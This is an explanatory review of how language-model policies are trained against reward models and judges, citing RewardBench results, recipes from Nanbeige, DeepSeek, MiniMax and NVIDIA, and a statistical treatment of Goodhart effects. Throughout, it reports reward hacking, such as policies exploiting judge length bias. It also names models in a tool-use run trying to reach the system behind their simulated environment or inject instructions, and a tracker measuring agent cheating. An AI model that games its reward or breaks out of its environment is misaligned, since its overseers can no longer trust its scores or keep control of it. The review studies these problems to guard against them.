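This ties the scores to the rating scale, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, so a single score has a meaning. A reward model that learns from preferences uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores how much better the chosen answer was. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of including that strength, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

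margin loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m · log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the chosen answer in a pair is much better than the rejected one and currently scores one point higher, the plain loss is 0.31, the margin loss 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. The margin loss becomes small only once the gap is well over three points. The scaled loss is the same as if the pair occurred three times in the data, and it involves no assumption about how large the gap should be.

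All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Their overall RewardBench scores were:

| Training | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0. Ratings and preferences were therefore about equally useful on their own, as long as the loss accounted for the strength of preference. The test has 2,985 comparisons, so chance alone can easily move a score this high by half a point.

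All the models in the second row started from the ratings model, which scored 93.0, and learned from both sets of labels. The plain loss lowered the score to 92.7, the margin loss left it unchanged, and only the scaled loss raised it, to 93.7. This counts against the explanation that the combined model scored higher just because it had learned from two sets of labels rather than one, though 0.7 points is a small improvement from one training run.

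Wang and colleagues raised the score to 94.1 by extrapolation. They extended the change in parameters from the ratings model to the combined model to 1.52 times its original size. They chose this factor by searching over 28 values, which makes the last 0.4 points less convincing than a gain from a single attempt.

Wang and colleagues also trained pairwise judges on the same data. A judge that learned to write out the annotators' justifications before naming a winner scored 88.1, and one that learned only to name the winner scored 90.0. Both did worse than the reward models, whereas Dong and colleagues found the reverse for reasoning. Fewer than 7,000 training pairs may be too few to teach a 70-billion-parameter model a new format, and Wang and colleagues caution that a larger or more structured dataset could change the outcome.

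The 94.1 model scored 85.7 on hard chat, against 91.4 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a rival open reward model. The two were within 2.2 points of each other where people had supplied the correct labels, but Skywork led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had supplied them. Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements, so part of its lead in accuracy on this fixed test may come from having learned GPT-4's preferences.

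The policy experiments also began with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. DPO learned directly from the preference pairs. PPO and REINFORCE, two reinforcement-learning methods, used the reward model that had scored 94.1:

| Policy | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 | 1,729 |
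| DPO with the scaled loss | 52.9 | 41.0 | 8.74 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 8.74 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 | 2,200 |

PPO trains an additional network to predict the reward, and rewards the policy for doing better than predicted. The form of REINFORCE used here samples four answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three. If the rewards are 2, 4, 4 and 6, the best answer is 2.67 above the average of the others and the worst is 2.67 below it. REINFORCE needs no prediction network, and it was much better at raising the reward.

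With the same reward model, the two optimisers ended 26 points apart on Arena-Hard, a larger gap than any change of scorer produced in these experiments. If a recipe changes both the scorer and the optimiser, attributing the improvement to the scorer could be badly wrong.

The REINFORCE policy also wrote answers 27% longer than the original model's. Its length-corrected AlpacaEval score still rose by 19.5 points, so verbosity probably doesn't account for the whole gain. However, all three benchmarks used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and the team also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoint to keep. Both reinforcement-learning policies learned from the combined reward model, so the headline results show that it can train a strong policy, but not how much worse a model trained on ratings alone would have done.

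### Pointwise, then pairwise reinforcement learning

Nanbeige4.1-3B, from February 2026, is the closest of these recipes to a direct test of adding a second scorer. The developers trained the policy against a reward model and then against a pairwise scorer, and *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* gives results after each stage:

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | Pointwise stage | Pairwise stage | Finished model |
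|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard V2 | 60.2 | 66.6 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| Multi-Challenge | 44.4 | 47.7 | 55.1 | 52.2 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 65.6 | 76.9 |

Multi-Challenge tests multi-turn conversations, and LiveCodeBench runs the model's programs against test cases. The last column includes later training on code and tool use.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model still repeated itself and reasoned for longer than necessary. The developers trained a reward model on a large collection of human preferences and found that it gave low scores to repetitive and hard-to-read answers. They then ran GRPO, sampling eight answers per prompt and using the reward model's score as the reward.

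On LiveCodeBench, the share of answers cut off at the length limit fell from 5.27% to 0.38%. A truncated program will normally fail its tests, so this drop of 4.9 points is enough to account for the whole four-point gain in correct programs, even if the model became no better at programming. Users still benefit from fewer truncated answers, and that benefit can be checked. Here the reward model corrected excessive length, whereas the usual worry is that reward models encourage it.

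The pairwise scorer for the second stage, which had learned from pairs of strong-model and weak-model answers, estimates a difference in reward, d(a, b), which is positive when it prefers answer a. If the answers change places, the estimate should keep its size and change its sign. A swap-consistency term adds a penalty when it doesn't:

swap penalty = average of (d(a, b) + d(b, a))²

If the scorer gives 1.2 in one order and −0.4 in the other, the sum is 0.8 and the penalty is its square, 0.64. If the second estimate were −1.2, the penalty would be zero. This term directly penalises any influence of position on the estimate, whereas putting the answers in random order, as Dong and colleagues did, only prevents position from predicting the label during training. The term has no effect on errors that survive a swap, such as always preferring the longer answer.

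The policy's reward in this stage was 1 if its answer beat a reference answer and 0 if it lost. If three of the eight answers in a group win, GRPO gives each winner an advantage of 1.29 and each loser −0.77. A narrow win earns the same reward as an overwhelming one, so the policy gets no extra reward for further exaggerating a feature that already wins.

Arena-Hard V2 rose by 7.2 points in the pairwise stage and Multi-Challenge by 7.4, more than in the pointwise stage, while LiveCodeBench stayed level. These results come from a single training sequence, and at least three things other than the pairwise format could explain them. The policy trained for longer, and a longer pointwise stage might also have brought further gains. The order of the stages may have mattered, since a policy that had already stopped repeating itself could have been easier to improve. The second scorer also learned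 from new data.

New data is the most likely of the three, because the developers gave it as their reason for adding the stage. They write that a shortage of high-quality preference data limited the pointwise stage, and that comparisons between strong and weak models were a way around the shortage. The new comparisons covered code and chat in the style of LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Some chats had several turns, and the scorer read the full conversation. Multi-Challenge tests that kind of conversation, and Arena-Hard takes its prompts from LMArena's users. Training a reward model on the same comparisons would have been the natural control, since it might have done as well.

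If the strong model wrote most of the preferred answers, the scorer can predict the labels by recognising that model's style. The developers' checklist filter removed pairs with doubtful winners, but it doesn't rule this out. A policy that learned to imitate the style could then do well on Arena-Hard V2, where the judge is another language model whose reliability is in question.

The earlier *Nanbeige4-3B* used pairwise scoring without a pointwise stage, but too much else changed for it to be a useful comparison. The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning and distillation from a larger model, followed by reinforcement learning in three stages, first on science and mathematics, then on code, and finally on creative writing and role-play, with a pairwise scorer and reference answers from strong models. The developers objected to using a general language model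 as the judge because it reasons at length before every verdict and because they considered training against it prone to reward hacking. They describe their own scorer as strongly resistant to hacking but report no experiment to support this, even though they also removed the KL penalty.

Between supervised fine-tuning and the finished model, Nanbeige4-3B's score rose from 45.5 to 60.0 on Arena-Hard V2 and fell from 42.6 to 41.2 on Multi-Challenge. Distillation and two other stages of reinforcement learning contributed to these changes, so the pairwise scorer's contribution is unknown. That scorer was for writing and role-play, and the model did not improve in long conversations. Nanbeige4.1-3B, whose pairwise scorer was trained on long conversations, improved substantially in them. The new data seems to explain this difference better than any general advantage of comparing answers.

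Supervised fine-tuning had an effect of similar size. With better examples, Nanbeige4.1-3B scored 60.2 on Arena-Hard V2 before any reinforcement learning, the same as the finished Nanbeige4-3B. That was 14.7 points above the earlier model's fine-tuned checkpoint, while the two scorer-based stages together added 13.6 points.

Nanbeige4.1-3B lost some of its earlier gain on Multi-Challenge during the later training on code and tools, when its score fell by 2.9 points and its LiveCodeBench score rose by 11.3. Losing earlier gains in this way is the known risk of using scorers one after another.

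The model card for Nanbeige's next release, Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026), describes reinforcement learning with rewards for outcomes and for intermediate steps, and reports mainly on agents that carry out long tasks with tools. It does not extend the comparison, because it has no separate pointwise or pairwise stage and no results for Arena-Hard V2 or Multi-Challenge. The new model also has a different architecture, which reuses its layers, so differences on the benchmarks that both releases report cannot be attributed to the scorers. These differences include a lower score on LiveCodeBench V6 (72.5 against 76.9) and a higher score on IMO-Answer-Bench, a test of competition mathematics (67.3 against 53.4).

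### Pointwise judges that learn from pairs

A judge that grades one answer at a time fits easily into reinforcement learning, but training it normally requires grades, which cost more to collect than choices between two answers. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge from preference pairs alone. The judge writes criteria for the prompt, some general and some specific to the request, then grades the answer by them. During training, it grades both answers in each pair several times. Each grade earns a reward if it falls on the correct side of the other answer's average, which is above it for the chosen answer and below it for the rejected one.

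Suppose the chosen answer receives 8, 8, 7 and 5, for an average of 7, and the rejected answer receives 7, 6, 6 and 5, for an average of 6. The 5 for the chosen answer and the 7 for the rejected answer earn nothing. The other six grades earn 1.2 each. A grade more than two points on the correct side of the other answer's average would have earned 1.4.

When Jian and colleagues gave a flat reward of 1.3 for any grade on the right side, instead of adding a small bonus for a clear difference, the 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training. They call this reward hacking, because the judge could earn the full reward with a negligible difference between the grades. *IRPM*, which describes a closely related method, reports nearly the opposite. In its experiments, a fixed reward for beating the other group's average worked best, and a reward that grew smoothly with the gap kept pushing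 the grades further apart until training failed. The two studies used different base models and data, so the safest reading is that judges trained in this way are sensitive to the exact shape of the reward.

Jian and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the same data and from the same Qwen3 models. The results split by benchmark:

| Scorer | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
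| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| Reward model, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| PaTaRM judge, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| Reward model, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| PaTaRM judge, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 |

RM-Bench presents answers in several styles to test whether style affects a scorer's judgements. Training made both reward models slightly worse on this test than the language models they started from. On the hardest pairs, the 8B reward model scored 56.2, against 62.8 for the language model it started from and 74.7 for the judge. A policy would have more room to exploit the reward model through style alone, even though the reward model has the higher score on RewardBench.

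The most careful downstream test held the data and base model constant and used each scorer to pick the best of eight answers. With Qwen3-4B generating the answers, a random pick won 14.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, the 8B reward model's pick won 14.7% and the judge's pick won 20.0%. With the stronger GPT-4o mini generating them, the results were nearly the same for the reward model (59.88%) and the judge (59.94%). On IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit, the judge scored two points higher than the reward model with Qwen3-4B and half a point lower with GPT-4o mini.

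Selecting from eight answers puts little pressure on a scorer. Jian and colleagues applied more by training policies with GRPO, but there the control was weaker. The opposing reward model was Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different base model and different training data:

| Policy | IFEval | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 40.1 | 66.7 |
| with DPO | 46.3 | 79.8 |
| with Skywork as scorer | 46.7 | 78.7 |
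| with the PaTaRM judge as scorer | 49.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| with DPO | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| with Skywork as scorer | 89.8 | 87.8 |
| with the PaTaRM judge as scorer | 90.9 | 89.2 |

InfoBench breaks each instruction into separate requirements and checks how many an answer meets. The Skywork figure of 78.7 is higher than both of its components (77.1 on easy instructions and 73.6 on hard ones), so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. The gains on IFEval are better evidence because IFEval doesn't use a learned scorer. They are considerable for the 7B base model and small for Qwen3-14B, which was already instruction-tuned.

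In a separate run on mathematics, policies trained with the judge did at least as well as those trained with a rule that checked the final answer. Qwen3-8B rose from 90.0% on the Math-500 test to 95.2% with the judge and 95.0% with the rule. Qwen3-0.6B rose from 72.2% to 78.0% with the judge and 76.4% with the rule. Unlike the rule, a judge can give credit for a solution that is right until the last step. All these figures come from step 96 of training, where the team stopped because of the cost, so they don't show whether the policies would have found weaknesses in the judge with more training.

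*IRPM* adds a pairwise judge to the comparison. All three scorers were trained from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 preference pairs. Averaged over two tests of scorers, the reward model scored 71.6, the pointwise judge 77.1 and the pairwise judge 77.7. Much of the judges' advantage over the reward model therefore seems to come from writing an assessment, and little from seeing both answers together. Removing the written critique from the 8B judge lowered its average by 2.4 points, which also suggests that writing an assessment helps, though by a smaller amount.

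In its policy experiment, *IRPM* trained Qwen2.5-7B on one set of prompts and changed only the scorer. With the pointwise judge, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than with Skywork's reward model or RRM, a pairwise judge. The pointwise judge also beat RM-R1, another pairwise judge, when it averaged four grades per answer, which raised the policy's accuracy to 56.6%. Scoring took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for RM-R1, and the 61 hours saved in policy training exceeded the 22 extra hours needed to train the judge. However, the other scorers were trained on different preference data, so the higher accuracy may be due as much to the data as to the way the judge grades.

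## What developers of large open-weight models report

Jian and colleagues stopped training their policies at step 96 because of the cost, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, for 10,400 steps. Longer training gives a policy more chances to exploit a scorer's weaknesses. Several large developers have described the weaknesses their policies exploited and how they responded. They rarely trained a second model with different scorers for comparison, so their reports are better evidence that a problem occurred than that a remedy solved it.

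### DeepSeek-R1 and its 400 steps of preference training

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used rules to grade mathematics and code, checking final answers and running programs against test cases. A reward model graded the rest, such as creative writing. Its preference data included the written reasoning behind each reward, which DeepSeek believed reduced the risk of reward hacking on some tasks.

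DeepSeek used only rules to reward R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that learned reward models had proved exploitable in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions, where no rule can identify a good answer.

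DeepSeek developed R1 to try to fix this. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand conversational examples and ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. It then fine-tuned again on a broader set of examples and ran a second stage of reinforcement learning, which added two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

The developers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions, labelled by DeepSeek-V3. It judged each pair four times, with the answers randomly assigned to positions A and B. The developers averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs with a score difference above 1. They also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected answers comparable across the data set, so that the reward model could not learn to equate length with quality.

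The safety model was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. It scores the policy's reasoning as well as its final answer, since harmful content can appear in either. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, so it doesn't constrain how the policy reasons.

Each of DeepSeek's general prompts belonged to either a helpfulness or a safety data set, and only the matching reward model graded the answer, so DeepSeek did not need a formula for balancing the two. This avoids the problems of scale and double counting that come with adding scores together, but it also means that no single score reflects the trade-off between helpfulness and safety in an answer. If the policy refuses a harmless request in the safety set, the safety model should not lower its score for refusing, and the helpfulness model does not score the answer at all.

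The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. It had found that training longer on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. If the batch size stayed at the first stage's 32 prompts, those 400 steps covered 12,800 prompts, including some reasoning problems. Dong and colleagues used 60,000 prompts in their three rounds of iterative DPO.

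The short duration probably mattered more than the KL penalty. In the first stage, the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy. It kept most of these settings for the second stage. Such a penalty discourages sudden changes but does not limit the policy's total drift, because the reference moves with the policy.

DeepSeek published one graph of the reward hacking. In a run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, declined. This fits one part of the definition of over-optimisation, because performance fell on a measure separate from the reward. It is weaker evidence that the policy was exploiting an error in the reward model, because DeepSeek gives no example of an answer that fooled the model, and training on chat prompts can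 erode programming skill by itself.

The released model did not suffer the same decline. DeepSeek tested a checkpoint after each stage:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | First fine-tuning | First RL stage | Second fine-tuning | Second RL stage (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
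| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

In the last stage, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7, while LiveCodeBench and AIME rose by less than two points each. The table has no checkpoint from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards were added, so it can't separate their effect from that of the earlier steps. As a rough comparison, AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8 in the first RL stage, which relied on rule-based rewards. The general prompts and preference rewards therefore probably account for most of the last stage's gains on these two benchmarks.

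It is less certain that users would notice an improvement of that size. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the preference pairs using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, the benchmark on which R1 then gained 16.7 points. A different model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the benchmark, and DeepSeek showed it only the final answers to limit length bias, but the policy had still been trained towards a standard very close to the benchmark's. The rise of 5.2 points on IFEval is smaller but more convincing, because a program checks the answers. DeepSeek links that gain to instruction-following data in the last rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the reward models may have contributed little to it.

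For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used supervised examples from human annotators and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. It describes scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open challenge.

### Correcting the scorer during training

DeepSeek tried to remove length bias before training by matching the lengths of the answers in its preference data. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, trained its reasoning model M1 partly with a generative reward model, a judge that compared answers on tasks without a simple rule for correctness. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the developers tested the judge offline and tried to correct its length bias in advance, but the policy still often came to favour longer answers during reinforcement learning.

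A fixed test can miss such a bias because it contains only the kinds of answers that existed when it was compiled. Suppose a judge scores answers of 300 and 600 words accurately but overrates anything above 2,000 words. If the longest answer in the test has 900 words, the judge passes. During training, the policy generates answers of many lengths, and once a few very long ones earn high rewards, it generates more of them. The judge then gives the wrong reward to a growing share of the answers.

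MiniMax therefore monitored length bias throughout training. When the policy began to write longer answers in a way that suggested it was exploiting the judge, the developers immediately recalibrated the judge. They also shaped, clipped and normalised the rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores caused by superficial features such as length.

Monitoring answer length alone would flag padding too often. R1-Zero's answers, for example, grew steadily longer during training while its accuracy on checkable problems rose. To recognise padding, a developer also needs a measure of quality other than the judge that may be rewarding it. After recalibrating the judge, the developer can no longer read the reward curve as a record of progress, because rewards from before and after the change come from different judges.

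Moonshot AI trained its open-weight model Kimi K2 (2025) with a critic that compares the policy's answers against written rubrics, and updated the critic during training. The critic can therefore adapt to kinds of answers that the policy did not give at the start. The updates need a source of correction outside the critic, because a critic that learned only from its own verdicts would keep its errors.

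### NVIDIA's judge and the cost of long reasoning

Nemotron 3 Nano, an open-weight model from the American chip maker NVIDIA, uses a judge that grades each of two answers and also compares them. NVIDIA had developed this type of judge earlier the same year with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preferences across many tasks and languages that followed HelpSteer2-Preference. The developers used GRPO to train a language model to predict the annotators' helpfulness scores and preference rankings.

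Asking the judge for both a grade and a comparison makes sense because annotators of the earlier data set often preferred one of two answers with the same helpfulness rating. Grades alone would make such pairs ties, while a comparison alone would identify the better answer but would not show whether both were good or both were poor.

The training method had also changed. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the judges did worse than the reward models, even when they were trained to write out the annotators' justifications. With reinforcement learning, a judge can use whatever reasoning earns the reward, as R1-Zero did with mathematics problems, instead of copying a written justification. HelpSteer3-Preference also introduced new data, so any improvement in the judge cannot be attributed to the change of method alone.

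NVIDIA then trained Nemotron 3 Nano against such a judge, with a base reward from pairwise comparisons, and the responses quickly grew longer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) distinguishes this from reward hacking. Most of the growth was in the reasoning before the answer, which the judge did not read, so the length of the reasoning could not have influenced the judge directly. The reasoning grew because the reward did not penalise its length, and extra reasoning may occasionally have improved an answer.

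M1 had the opposite problem, because its judge rewarded length directly. Correcting the judge was the right response there, but it would not have helped NVIDIA, whose judge was not at fault. NVIDIA instead added a charge for length to the reward:

final reward = base reward + λ_think · b_think + λ_answer · b_answer

The two b terms are bonuses, one for having shorter reasoning than the other responses to the same prompt and one for having a shorter answer. The two λ coefficients weight these bonuses. The bonuses add up to zero across all responses to a prompt, so longer responses receive negative bonuses.

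In a constructed example, four responses have reasoning of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Scaling the lengths so that the shortest gets 1 and the longest 0 gives 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.6 leaves bonuses of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.6. With λ_think at 0.5, the longest response gets a higher total reward than the shortest only if its base reward is more than 0.5 higher.

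The bonuses would be the same if every length were ten times greater, so a difficult prompt that needs long reasoning isn't at a disadvantage against an easy one. The length penalty of Dong and colleagues, by contrast, subtracted the same amount per character on every prompt. But a relative bonus has no fixed target, so if all responses to a prompt are much too long, the shortest one still gets a bonus.

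A policy could also exploit a length bonus by writing short, useless answers. NVIDIA guarded against this by giving a conciseness bonus only to high-quality responses. The judge decides which responses qualify, so this safeguard depends on the judge being reliable.

### Length control in later training

Developers were still dealing with length in a later project at the end of 2026. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a newer NVIDIA model, using tasks written by experts. Three of the five training runs adjusted the reward for length or persistence.

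One of these runs penalised long responses only if they had failed, meaning their reward was no higher than their group's average. The penalty began at 32,768 tokens and increased over the next 16,384 to a maximum of 0.25. If the increase was linear, a failed response of 40,960 tokens lost 0.125. Late in the run, the developers also added a small group-relative length term. Like the conciseness bonus in Nemotron 3 Nano, the penalty for failed responses ties length to quality, so that the policy doesn't learn to cut short reasoning that works.

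The tool-use run in this project also dealt with outright cheating. The reward was mainly the share c of required criteria that the model met. If the model made a change that nobody had asked for, the reward became:

R = 0.25c − 0.25

A model that met every criterion but caused such a side effect got 0, and one that met 80% of them got −0.05. A model that tried to reach the system behind the simulated environment, or to inject instructions, always got −0.25. Unlike a sum, this rule doesn't let good work make up for a violation, but it works only if the checks detect the violation.

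These runs had no KL penalty. Nanbeige4-3B was also trained without one, and DeepSeek used a very small one. These developers replaced or supplemented the KL penalty with more specific measures, such as a limit on the number of steps, a length penalty or a correction to the judge. Such measures interfere less with useful changes in the policy, but they only protect against problems that the developer has anticipated or noticed.

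### Missing controls

DeepSeek ran one controlled test of a reward, although the reward was a simple rule. To stop R1 from mixing languages, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Mixing got steadily worse without the reward, whereas with it the language remained consistent, mathematics performance stayed about the same and coding performance fell slightly.

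To test the helpfulness and safety models in the same way, DeepSeek would have had to repeat the last 400 steps without them. It says the whole R1 training phase took 41,000 GPU hours, or $82,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Repeating 400 steps would have cost only part of that, so the price of computing alone doesn't explain why such comparisons are rare. A company that wants to release a strong model has little reason to train a deliberately incomplete one, even if outsiders would learn a great deal from it.

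Without that comparison, it is hard to tell which change produced an improvement. DeepSeek's second RL stage introduced new prompts and two reward models, and lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the policy's answers are. MiniMax recalibrated its judge and changed the rewards in several other ways. At either company, some of these changes may have worked well while others had no effect.

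Developers also choose what to publish. If a report doesn't mention reward hacking, the developers may have seen none, not looked for it, or left it out. This makes MiniMax's admission that its precautions often failed valuable, since a company gains little from publishing such an admission. Greater openness would let others run the missing comparisons. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA promised to release the weights of the whole model family, its training recipes and more than 10 trillion tokens of data.

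Independent tests can measure how a finished model behaves, but tracing that behaviour to a training stage is difficult. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* listed open-weight models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. The test gives agents tasks with flaws they can exploit, so a high rate of cheating doesn't show that preference training caused it.

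Another comparison gives a reason to doubt that it did. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and a base model but differ in all their later training. It links reward hacking to training dominated by reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero's was, but notes that the comparison is observational. DeepSeek had used a learned reward model to train V3 but only rule-based rewards to train R1-Zero.

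## What theory predicts about optimising several imperfect scorers

A simple probability model can isolate the effect of adding a scorer, whereas a large training run changes too many things at once. Whoever builds the model sets how large the scorers' errors are and how they relate to one another, and the predictions depend on these assumptions.

### Why high scores contain errors

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error. Across a policy's answers to one prompt, quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer is therefore unbiased over the full set of answers.

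The scorer's errors do not average zero over the answers with high scores. An answer can score 3 because it is very good, because the scorer overrated it, or both. Quality and error vary by the same amount here, so each accounts for half of the score on average, and an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. Similarly, students with the best marks in one exam tend to do a little worse in the next because some of them were lucky the first time.

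In best-of-16, the highest score averages 2.50, so the chosen answer has an expected quality of 1.25, or 1.25 standard deviations above the average answer. With an error-free scorer, the expected quality would be 1.77.

### Scorers that share their errors

Now suppose a developer averages the scores of k such scorers, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The averaged error has variance

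v = r + (1 − r) / k

and the expected quality of an answer is its averaged score divided by 1 + v. Each scorer's error has a part that all the scorers share, with variance r, and a part of its own, with variance 1 − r. Averaging shrinks the separate parts and leaves the shared part as it was.

| Scorers | Variance of averaged error | Expected quality per point of score | Quality gain from best-of-16 |
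|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Three, r = 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 1.29 |
| Any number, r = 0.8 (upper limit) | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.32 |
| Two, r = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1.40 |
| Three, r = 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.53 |
| One without errors | 0 | 1.00 | 1.77 |

Three independent scorers recover more than half of the quality lost to a single scorer's errors, but three whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 recover less than a tenth. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues find the same levelling-off for questions with two possible answers. If each scorer on its own picks the right answer 84% of the time, the paper's formula gives 96% for three independent scorers and 86% for three with a correlation of 0.8. Adding more scorers with that correlation never raises accuracy above 87%.

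Scorers with a common origin are likely to make correlated errors. If raters favoured confident answers, every scorer trained on their choices can pick up that preference, whether it grades one answer or compares two. Scorers built from the same base model may also misread the same technical answers. The reward model and preference model of Dong and colleagues shared both a base model and preference data. In the table, two scorers with a correlation of 0.2 do better than any number with a correlation of 0.8, so a developer adding a scorer should look for different training data before a different format.

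Agreement between scorers does not show how much error they share. In this model, the scores of two scorers have a correlation of (1 + r)/2, which is 0.9 when r is 0.8. A pair of much more accurate scorers, with independent errors of variance 1/9, would also have a correlation of 0.9. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs a set of answers whose quality is known from another source.

In this model, when the scorers are equally accurate and equally correlated, no rule for combining scores can do better than the average, because the average contains all the information the scores carry about quality. Taking the minimum of three independent scores yields a gain of about 1.4, against 1.53 for the average. A developer therefore has reason to prefer the minimum only if they expect a different kind of error from those in the model.

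### Why this model never predicts a decline

Expected quality in this model is a fixed fraction of the score, so it keeps rising as the developer selects harder. Best-of-1,000 with one scorer gives a gain of 2.29, where an error-free scorer would give 3.24. About 29% of the possible gain is lost at every level of selection.

Training with a KL penalty leads to the same conclusion. The score is quality plus error, so the ideal policy weights each answer by e^(score/β) = e^(quality/β) × e^(error/β). If quality and error are independent, the error factor does not change the distribution of quality and only moves the policy further from its starting point. Compared with an error-free scorer, the same gain in quality requires twice the KL divergence with one imperfect scorer, 1.33 times with three whose errors are independent, and 1.87 times with three whose errors have a correlation of 0.8.

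Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Their theorem assumes that quality and error are independent and light-tailed (extreme values become exponentially rare), that quality has no upper limit, and that scores vary continuously. Expected quality then grows without limit as the KL penalty approaches zero. A companion theorem covers a developer who keeps only answers above some minimum score. It also assumes independence and unlimited quality, and it requires large errors to become rare faster than any exponential curve, as normally distributed errors do.

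In experiments with real reward models, which the next section covers, quality does rise and then fall, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

### Rare but enormous errors

Suppose a scorer has the same normal errors as before but also gives ten extra points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality. The expected quality of the answers above a minimum score is then:

| Minimum score | Normal errors only | With the rare ten-point error |
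|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.04 |

Stricter selection helps at first, but at a minimum score of 5, more than 80% of the remaining answers are there because of the ten-point error, and their quality is ordinary. Above a minimum score of about 7, quality slowly starts to rise again, because almost all the remaining answers have the same ten-point error and stricter selection favours the better ones. With a heavy-tailed error, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve at extreme values, rarer and larger errors are always possible, so quality doesn't recover.

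Kwa and colleagues prove that when answers are selected by a minimum score, their expected quality can return to that of an unselected answer as the minimum rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The proof assumes that quality and error are independent, that average quality is finite, and that the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality.

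A KL penalty does not rule this out, because a policy can obtain very high rewards by changing very few of its answers. Suppose the starting model gives an answer with a reward of 1,000 once in a million times, and the new policy gives it once in 100 times. The average reward rises by 10 at a KL divergence of 0.08, which is less than the 0.19 from choosing the better of two samples. If the starting model gave an answer with a reward of a million once in a trillion times, giving it once in 100,000 times would add the same 10 points at a KL divergence of 0.00015. Under a light tail where a reward of 1,000 has a probability of e^(−1000), giving that answer once in 100 times would require a KL divergence of about 10.

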